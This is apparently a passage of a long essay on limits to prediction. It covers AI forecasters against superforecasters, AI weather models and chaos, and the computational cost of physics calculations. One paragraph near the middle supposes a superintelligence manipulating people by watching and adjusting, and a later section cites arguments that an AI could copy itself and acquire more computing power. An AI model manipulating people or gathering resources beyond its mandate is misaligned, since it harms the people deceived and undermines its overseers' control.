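The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that collects AI systems' probabilities for future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported an earlier round of results in which the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, still behind the superforecasters. The paper also mentioned that Nate Silver, the election forecaster, expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

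Cowen's forecast has held up better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave p = 0.41, and tests of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave values between 0.14 and 0.16. Values this high mean that the data can't distinguish the systems from the superforecasters, but they don't show that the two are equally accurate.

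Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half, called "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often require judgment about one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data-series questions in May. In July, Cassi became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

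Harford reports that in autumn 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9 overall on the benchmark's index, the best AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little above 61. The index equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect forecasts would score 100 and always answering 50% would score 50. Harford considers the superforecasters' score much better than guessing but far from perfect.

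The scores don't show how much closer to 100 a forecaster could get. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. All of that error would be avoidable if good enough research could have settled every question in advance. But if every event on the test had a true probability of either 11% or 89%, none of it would be, because even a perfect forecaster would be expected to score about the same.

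The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that it consists of forecasts 39 superforecasters made once, in July 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute adjusts for differences in difficulty with a statistical method that it admits becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the announcement within about a week. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The company's earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that they faced many questions under severe time pressure. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company assigns at least 16 to even a basic client job. AI developers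 now know where the data questions come from and can prepare for them.

The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction mentions them. Some superforecasters had also raised doubts before the announcement. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the baseline by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert did. Many of the superforecasters thought that beating it would mean little. One noted that, with new systems entering every two weeks, some system would eventually beat the baseline by chance.

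### Whether anyone beats the market

Good Judgment also complains that AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, entrants can see a recent price, which is a fairly good forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the price unchanged.

Dominus measured how much entrants improve on the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions in August 2026, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested, since a couple will look good by luck among so many. Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest, and Dominus thinks they still deserve some credit because other people had singled them out before the analysis. On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' Brier score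 was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. If the difference is real, about a sixth of the market's error was avoidable.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the entrants. ForecastBench scores them against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt and somewhat more accurate. Copying the older price would still give an index of about 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own basic models score 68.1 when they are given the price. Without it they score 51.5, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time. Nearly all of ordinary models' success on these questions therefore comes from the people and programs that trade in the markets.

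An AI system can be less accurate than the market and still provide information that market prices lack. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that was less accurate than prices in heavily traded markets. When researchers combined its forecasts with those prices, however, the result was more accurate than the prices alone. This can happen when the two make different errors. If the true probability is 70%, the market price implies 60% and the AI forecasts 85%, the AI is further off, but the average of the two, 72.5%, is closer than either.

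Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction uses elections as its example, and the US midterms of November 2026 tested human forecasters against a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote, but includes no AI system. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If the Republican won, the scores were 0.108 and 0.130. Sixteen races is a small sample, and the races were not independent. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and a good night for the party helped their scores in all three.

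The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI did no better or worse than the market and that, according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market prices. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were 100% sure of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but their greater certainty improved the Brier score for that decision by less than 0.01.

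### Bots against professionals on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving AI programs and people the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and compared their combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts.

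The score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. A negative score means the professionals did better. The Metaculus figures for the seasons through spring 2026 include confidence intervals. The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
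| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The bots showed no sign of catching up during the first four seasons, then closed nearly the whole gap in less than a year.

On yes-or-no questions, a lead of one point per question means that someone using the better team's forecasts to bet against the other's would grow their money by about 1% per bet. In mid-2025, a bettor using the professionals' forecasts would have doubled their money against the bots about every three and a half questions. By spring 2026, doubling would have taken about 55 questions. The bettor in the earlier example, who knows that an event priced at 60% is really 70% likely, has a lead of about 2.2 points.

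A 2.2-point edge would still be hard to detect in these tournaments. The interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may already have had an edge that large, or the professionals may have had one twice as large. Scores varied so much from question to question that season that detecting a 2.2-point edge reliably would take more than 500 shared questions.

Individual bots trail the professionals by more than the bot team does. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots helps only up to a point. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

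Results also varied by question type. The spring bots led by 3.47 points on numerical questions, but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures because there were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions.

### The reported profits

Some bots make a lot of money, which may seem odd if the best bots are only about as good as the best people. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another firm, FutureSearch, told him it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims, though he allows that luck could explain the second result. Founders whose bots lost money also have less reason to talk about it.

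The Kalshi profit requires less skill than its size might suggest. Growing $35 into $2 million takes just under 16 doublings. At 32 bets per doubling, that is about 500 successive bets, or two to three a day for seven months. A forecaster who was regularly ten percentage points closer to the truth than the price could do this if there were enough badly priced contracts.

Speed helps to find mispriced markets. Alexander points out that people need hours to spot and study one, and can then put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can work through hundreds of markets a week. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the founder said no. The AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. The payoff levels off here because the market contains only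 so much money to win, and it would do so even if the forecasts kept improving.

De Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that thoroughness also explains much of the bots' progress in tournaments. He works with Preseen, the firm behind the Kalshi profit. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks that they are close, and that judgment matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of research they don't have time to do. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He says such a system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

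Most of this advantage comes from speed rather than intelligence in the narrow sense. Speed still lowers the error, because a forecaster who has read the Ethiopian results has information that others lack. Heylighen is right that reliable information is limited, but forecasters leave plenty of it unread even when it is public.

### A ceiling or a crossing

When an AI system first matches people, its performance doesn't show whether it will level off there or keep improving, so Alexander proposes to wait and see. If AI forecasters stay at about the level of the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a strong case, perhaps for other skills as well. If they keep improving, the human level was not a special limit. In July 2026, he expected to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

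Some of the evidence already suggests a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 but only one more point by summer, though that last change is too small to distinguish from chance. The confidence intervals also imply that question-by-question differences between the two teams were less than half as large in spring 2026 as in mid-2025. Two forecasters approaching the same limit should converge like this, but so should any two who read the same news and see the same market prices, even if neither is near a limit.

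The two teams don't agree completely, so we can look for avoidable error without waiting. If both had the same information and had reached the limit, they would give the true probability every time, and their forecasts would be identical. When two forecasts *f* and *g* differ, their average has an expected Brier score that is (f − g)²/4 lower than the mean of their two scores. The teams' spring scores varied about as much as they would if one team said 60% and the other 70%. Averaging forecasts that far apart lowers the expected score by 0.0025 relative to the teams' mean, so at least that much error was still avoidable. That is small enough that Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it "near" the limit, but it is only a minimum, because comparing the teams doesn't reveal mistakes they both make.

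People and machines seem to share some mistakes. The main example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) is the progress of AI itself, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Errors in the same direction year after year are probably avoidable, though a single missed 5% forecast could be bad luck. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they also did markedly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins. The experts Alexander spoke to believed that the top superforecasters were still ahead on these questions.

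Another reason to doubt that the bots have reached their ceiling, according to De Neufville, is that some of their faults look easy to fix. For example, they can't always read web pages that people can. He considers their misuse of probability and their overconfidence more fundamental and harder to fix, though probably not insurmountable. Correcting these faults should lower the bots' error, but it might only move them from slightly worse than the best human forecasters to slightly better.

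A small lead of this kind would leave the prediction in dispute, because people could disagree about what "meaningfully" means. A Brier score 0.01 better than the superforecasters' would look minor on a leaderboard, but it would double a bettor's money every few dozen bets. The phrase about simple automated tools is also open to dispute. According to de Neufville, top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so a contest between people with good tools and AI alone may soon be partly a contest between two AI systems.

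The Forecasting Research Institute planned to replace the 2024 baseline with a new round of superforecasts in autumn 2026. Harford wrote in mid-October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to settle little if superforecasters again work alone and answer only once. It would prefer an open contest on questions that governments and companies choose, in which AI systems and human forecasters update their forecasts as events unfold.

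## Weather prediction: what chaos leaves for a better forecaster to gain

Theory and simulation give an estimate of how much of the error in weather forecasts is irreducible, whereas nobody knows this for political forecasts. Weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the time of year. Most meteorologists think this happens after about two weeks. AI models have greatly improved forecasts within that range, and two researchers have used one to question the two-week limit.

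### How a small error grows

In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations that became the standard example of chaos. They contain no randomness, yet two almost identical starting states soon develop quite differently. If the error doubles every *d* days, it is 2^(t/d) times its initial size after *t* days. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the most that the user can tolerate, which takes

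T = d × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose that *d* is two days and the initial error is an eighth of what the user can tolerate. The error reaches the tolerable limit after three doublings, so the forecast lasts six days. Extending it by six days requires measurements eight times as accurate, and adding another six requires a further eightfold improvement. Returns diminish but have no ceiling, since accurate enough measurements could extend the forecast to any date.

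How fast errors double depends on what is being forecast. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of large storm systems double about every three days, while errors in individual clouds double faster and errors in smaller-scale turbulence faster still. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, give a doubling time of about a day for errors as large as those in current forecasts.

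### Why better measurement runs out

In the title of his talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People usually connect this "butterfly effect" with the 1963 equations, but the climate physicist Tim Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that Lorenz meant a stronger result, which Lorenz had published in 1969. The atmosphere has motions of many sizes, and errors in the small ones grow quickly and spread to the large ones. Even if forecasters eliminate the errors at one scale, errors at the next smaller scale grow even faster and still spread upward. Lorenz concluded that two nearly identical states become completely different within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

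Palmer illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts accurately for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes captures smaller motions. If errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the change adds 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and with further halvings the total approaches 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. The table compares this with simple chaos, in which each halving of the initial error adds two days.

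| Number of halvings | Simple chaos: halving the initial error | Many scales: halving the width of the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 13 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 27 | 14.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 14 |

Halving the width of the boxes also multiplies the computation by about eight, because the model must calculate four times as many columns of air and take time steps half as long.

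The two-week figure is less exact than the example suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 paper that extrapolated from an early computer model. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged. More realistic simulations have since given limits of 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

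Selz and Craig looked for the limit in a modern physics-based model by shrinking the starting errors to as little as a thousandth of their present size. Until the errors reached a tenth of their present size, each equal percentage cut extended the forecast by the same amount, as the formula predicts. After that the gains shrank, and the forecast range levelled off at 12 to 13 days. All the runs began from one date in June 2021, and the exact range depends on how much error the user tolerates. But if the result is typical, forecasters could cut their starting errors by about 90% before the limit made much difference.

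### What AI models have added

A conventional weather model solves the equations of fluid flow. An AI weather model learns from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its present state, then repeats the step. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), such models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need far less computing. An earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would take 10^30 years of records applied only to the method of searching those records for a day that closely resembled today. Neural networks can learn general patterns and apply what happened in one region to another.

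The clearest gains have come in forecasting hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a model in *Nature* whose three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind extent were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) equates this one-day gain with a decade of progress at the usual rate.

The model has also done well on live storms. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that it predicted tracks more accurately than any other model in the 2025 Atlantic season, with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts second. The official forecasters are experts who can consult the models, including this one. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported in September that the model was leading again,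 ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

Most of the extra day seems to come from better inference, which is intelligence in the narrow sense. The model learned from existing atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms, without a new network of satellites or buoys. It also works with data about a hundred times coarser than traditional models use, although meteorologists had thought fine detail was the key to predicting a storm's strength. DeepMind says nobody fully understands how it does this, which makes it a candidate for what Smith calls a cloud law. By the formula, gaining a day through measurement alone would require cutting the starting errors by 29% if they double every two days, or by half if they double every day.

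Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Coarse data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow, but a neural network can still learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version's for only 2.0. In a much simpler artificial system, networks trained on complete data forecast the large-scale motions about seven times worse than networks trained on coarse data. Similarly, deeper search sometimes made the handicapped chess program play worse.

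Better data are still necessary. AI models learn from complete maps of the atmosphere and start each forecast from one. Palmer notes that a physics-based model has to produce these maps from scattered observations. AI models also do poorly on extremes unlike any in their training data.

Fast computation is a separate benefit. DeepMind's model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so in 2026 it ran 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50 the year before. If an outcome has a 1% chance, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 scenarios will include it, whereas about ten in 1,000 should. The extra scenarios therefore help with rare dangers, such as a storm that suddenly strengthens. But running twenty times as many reduces the random error in the estimated probabilities only by a factor of about 4.5, and it doesn't correct a mistake that all the scenarios share.

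### A test of the two-week limit, with hindsight

A better three-day forecast is well within the two-week limit, so none of these gains is evidence against it. Vonich and Hakim tested the limit by asking how far ahead an AI model could forecast from the best possible starting conditions. They used GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, and 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error.

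The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in the starting conditions. They reduced the squared error at day ten by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of forecasts that the researchers tuned over 32 days, the model stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days. The researchers argue that no starting conditions should have worked this well if chaos ruled out useful forecasts after two weeks.

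The tuning used the later weather, so one can object that these were not forecasts. *30-day forecast*, a news story in *Science* (Voosen, 2025), reported that outside experts were cautious about the adjustments for this and other reasons. Vonich and Hakim agree that they cannot find the right starting conditions in advance, and claim only that such conditions exist.

Even that claim depends on whether GraphCast represents chaos correctly. Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically realistic way. Two showed no limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted. The others showed signs of a limit, but these came from numerical noise, which disappeared in two of the models when they ran on a different kind of processor. Selz and Craig therefore trust the conventional models more on this question. Vonich and Hakim suggest that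 the AI models may be right, and that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists think.

The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting conditions alone and tuned the model instead. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of 1% of the model's size, reduced the error at day ten by 86%, about as much as tuning the starting conditions did. A close fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim can't rule out that both kinds of tuning merely fitted the particular weather that occurred,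 and they are now less sure that their earlier result shows a longer limit.

The same study also tested keeping changes to the starting conditions only if they improved both models' forecasts. Over ten days, the error fell by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. These reductions are probably a better guide to what improved starting conditions could achieve, although the two models may share some faults and the method still relied on hindsight. The two-week estimate has held so far, but the evidence for it comes mainly from simulations.

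### From weather to any chaotic system

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that no instrument is perfectly precise and that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects things people can see. They conclude that a chaotic system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence".

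Heninger uses pinball as an example. A ball that hits a round bumper slightly off its expected point leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error grows as the ball travels, to about five times its original size if the next bumper is two radii away. At that rate, an error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces. A player who measured the ball a thousand times more accurately, if physics allowed it, could predict only about four more bounces.

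The argument is sound for detailed, long-range prediction. But the logarithm describes the returns to accuracy, and the returns to intelligence also depend on how much accuracy a better forecaster can get from the same measurements, which is how the hurricane model gained a day.

Heninger and Johnson also point out that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable when its details are not, although in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) use this predictability in *S2S-JEPA* to forecast the weather two weeks to two months ahead. Their AI model leaves out fine detail and predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matches the leading physics-based system and does better on several measures in weeks five and six.

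Heninger and Johnson's argument is most relevant to AI risk when applied to people. They think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. This may be true, but ordinary swindlers manipulate people without such precision, by watching how the victim responds and adjusting.

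### Control without long-range prediction

The skilled pinball player can't foresee 12 bounces either, but does much the same with the flippers. Suppose a ball's distance from its target doubles every second. Once a second, a controller measures the distance to within a millimetre and immediately moves the ball back by the measured amount. An error of up to one millimetre remains and doubles before the next correction, so the ball never strays more than two millimetres from the target. To predict the ball's position equally well a minute ahead without touching it, an observer would have to know its starting position to within about a millionth of the width of a proton.

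Chaos can make control easier, because a small push now has a large effect later. But the controller has to measure and act faster than errors grow, and it soon loses control if it is cut off from the system. Opponents who can also observe and act may undo each push, and they may need much less intelligence to do so if they react faster. Some systems are too large to push with the means available. Nobody can steer a hurricane, for example, so people evacuate its path, which requires a few days' warning rather than a month's.

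Unpredictability therefore hinders a planner who must fix every step in advance much more than one who can observe events and adjust. The second planner needs less foresight, but it needs sensors and a way to act throughout the plan.

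## Calculating materials and molecular machines from physical law

An ideal crystal has a simple structure and physicists know the exact equation for it, but solving that equation takes too much computation. Weather forecasting is limited instead by measurement, because forecasters can solve their equations well enough but can't measure the starting state precisely. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal used the crystal example to argue that some tasks would defeat even a superintelligence. An AI system with internet access could look up every physical law that matters in daily life, but titotal thinks it would often lack the computing time to use them.

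The main example is the band gap, the range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. It sets the colour of an LED and the part of sunlight that a solar cell absorbs, and transistors depend on it. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any new material to within 1%, given only its chemical make-up and crystal structure. A less accurate calculation could predict the wrong colour for an LED. A gap of 2.3 electronvolts (a unit of energy) gives green light at a wavelength of 539 nanometres. If the true gap were 10% smaller, the light would be orange, at 599 nanometres, but a 1% difference would leave it green.

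### The cost of an exact answer

Schrödinger's equation governs how electrons behave in atoms and solids. Solving it means finding the wavefunction, which gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Electrons repel one another, so a physicist can't work out each one separately and combine the results.

Suppose that a grid divides space into K points along each dimension. One electron can be at any of K^3 points, two electrons have K^3 × K^3 possible arrangements, and N electrons have

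K^(3N)

The smallest repeating unit of table salt contains one sodium atom with 11 electrons and one chlorine atom with 17, so N is 28. Just storing the wavefunction with only ten grid points per dimension would require 10^84 numbers, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

titotal's next figure is wrong. It gives the repeating unit of titanium dioxide 1,000 electrons, and so 10^3000 numbers. In rutile, the most common form, the unit contains two titanium atoms with 22 electrons each and four oxygen atoms with 8 each. That makes 76 electrons and 10^228 numbers. The figure for salt is also too high, because electrons are identical and swapping two of them changes only the sign of the wavefunction. Allowing for this, and for the two possible spin states of each electron, leaves about 10^63 numbers, which is still trillions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Neither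 correction makes the exact calculation possible.

Returns to computing power diminish very steeply here. With ten grid points per dimension, a computer needs a thousand times the memory to handle one more electron.

But K^(3N) is the size of only one way of writing the answer down. The band gap is a single number, and there may be shorter ways to calculate it. A quantum computer could hold the salt wavefunction in about 280 quantum bits, since 2^280 is roughly 10^84. Preparing the right wavefunction is harder than having enough quantum bits to hold it. titotal expects useful quantum computers to be many years away, but considers them a more promising way around the problem than machine learning.

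### Two approximations and the errors they leave

Physicists usually avoid the wavefunction. Density functional theory replaces it with the electron density, which gives only the average amount of electron charge at each point. On the same grid, that takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10^84. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory would be exact if physicists knew one missing term, the exchange-correlation functional. This term converts the density into the part of the energy that comes from quantum interactions between electrons, and it has the same form for every molecule and material. Nobody knows that form, so physicists have to approximate it, and all the difficulty of the original problem lies in that approximation.

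The simplest approximation, LDA (the local density approximation), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform electron gas. Its running time grows as N^3, where N is the number of electrons. A more accurate method, GW, better describes how electrons affect one another, but its running time grows as N^4. titotal supposes that a supercomputer with 128 processor cores needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 outer electrons, typical of a simple oxide. The inner electrons matter less, so programs can approximate them. If the two methods differ only in their power of N, GW takes N times as long.

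| Outer electrons | LDA (N^3) | GW (N^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |
| Error in the band gap | Often a factor of two or more | 7 to 11% even for some simple materials |

The arithmetic is right, although titotal leaves out the constant factors by which real programs also differ in speed. A thousandfold increase in computing power now allows ten times as many electrons with LDA and 5.6 times as many with GW, instead of one more electron. Computer scientists call such running times polynomial because they grow as a fixed power of the problem's size. They usually class them as efficient, but the last column shows that they can still be far too long.

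Longer runs don't remove the errors, which come from the approximations themselves. titotal takes the GW errors from a comparison physicists published in 2006. A quick version of GW missed some band gaps by 20% or more. The full version was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The original question is therefore a trick question, since no method in use could guarantee accuracy within 1% for every material, however long it ran.

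titotal infers that a superintelligence might fail as well, because mathematics sets some limit to the accuracy that anyone can reach in a given time. Such a limit must exist, but 20-year-old results from human physicists say little about where it is. One reader asked whether physicists would still be using GW if they had another century to work on the problem.

Even rough calculations are useful when experiments follow. To find a material with a certain property among 1,000 candidates, a laboratory can run a quick calculation that rejects 90% of them, then a slower one that rejects 90% of the rest. It then has to make and test only the last ten.

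Some errors would remain even if a computer solved the equation exactly, because impurities and temperature affect the band gap of a real piece of silicon. titotal compares this to guessing someone's password on the first try after a week of conversation. A password of ten letters and digits has about 4 × 10^15 possibilities (titotal's figure of 10^14 is right for lower-case letters alone), and knowing the person would make some far more likely than others. But if the password is the name a stranger gave to a childhood cat, the conversation may contain no clue to it. The band gap of an ideal crystal differs from such a password because the equation and the structure together determine it.

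### A functional learned from data

When titotal wrote, machine learning mainly made existing calculations faster, and titotal could neither rule out nor count on more accurate calculations. One possible way to make them more accurate was a better exchange-correlation term, and progress has since come from improving that term.

For decades, chemists wrote approximate functionals by hand and ranked them on a ladder. Computing time grows as N^3 on the lower rungs and as N^4, N^5 or more on the higher ones, which were usually more accurate. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, trained a neural network called Skala to calculate the term from the density. Skala's computing time also grows as N^3, but it is more accurate than the leading functionals from the next rung up on a standard set of tests covering molecules of the main-group elements, such as carbon, oxygen and chlorine.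 Its weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. Chemists generally want errors below about 1 before they rely on a calculation to predict laboratory results.

The speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so small errors in the barrier greatly change the predicted speed. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the prediction by a factor of about 5, and an error of 2.8 changes it by a factor of about 110. Skala's errors for particular barriers may be smaller or larger than its average.

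The network learned from about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from calculations that require much more computation and are only practical for small molecules. These reference values agree with experiment to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. An earlier version of Skala learned from only about 150,000, and the larger set helped make the new version more accurate with the same order of computation. So the team used computation and a better learning method to improve on decades of hand-made formulas, without new laboratory measurements.

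This doesn't answer titotal's question, because the tests measured the energies of molecules, not the band gaps of crystals. Skala is also less complete than its score suggests, because it doesn't learn dispersion, the weak attraction between molecules that aren't chemically bonded to each other, and relies on a standard correction for it. But its accuracy does show that the old trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation came partly from the limits of the people writing the formulas.

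### Whether hard problems hold back an able solver

Computational complexity theory is the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

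Several writers have concluded that AI can't get far ahead of people. In the technologist Ramez Naam's version of the argument, the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could supply twice the effort, which is enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so there would be no runaway growth.

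Gwern Branwen answers such arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He argues that an AI system could always produce another as capable as itself by copying itself, which takes almost no resources, and that Naam's model holds computing power fixed, when a capable system could acquire more. The general argument he is answering is that most important problems are NP-hard, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best solver would therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gain only slightly more, and make little difference to the world in the long run.

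Branwen disputes every step of the argument. NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, but most users need good answers in ordinary cases. Mathematicians have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way.

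Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two solvers whose running times grow at the same rate can differ a thousandfold in speed. Small advantages can decide a competition or accumulate over time. Branwen points out that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse without seeming much better at catching mice, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron surely brought less than the last, yet humans have transformed the planet. Branwen concludes that complexity results show at most that neither people nor machines are omnipotent.

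That is right about complexity classes, but the value of an approximation depends on how its error compares with the differences that matter for the task. A delivery route 0.05% longer than the shortest one is nearly as good, while a chemist who gets an energy barrier slightly wrong may pick a reaction that doesn't work at all. A general theorem about hard problems doesn't determine whether an approximation is accurate enough for a particular task.

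Readers of titotal made the same case with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes proteins fold into. Protein folding is NP-hard in standard simplified models, and critics once asked Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could solve it without planet-sized computers. AlphaFold later predicted most structures well on ordinary computers. titotal replies that this shows only that the limit for proteins was higher than people had thought, and that the predictions are about 90% accurate, not 99.9%.

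Proteins were also a favourable case. Evolution keeps those that fold quickly and reliably, so predicting the structures of natural proteins is probably much easier than the general problem, although AI systems have since designed working proteins that never evolved. AlphaFold also learned from a public archive of structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, while Skala learned from the 400,000 calculated energies. A learned approximation seems to need either a large stock of measurements or a slow but trustworthy calculation to learn from.

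### An assumed limit that AI removed

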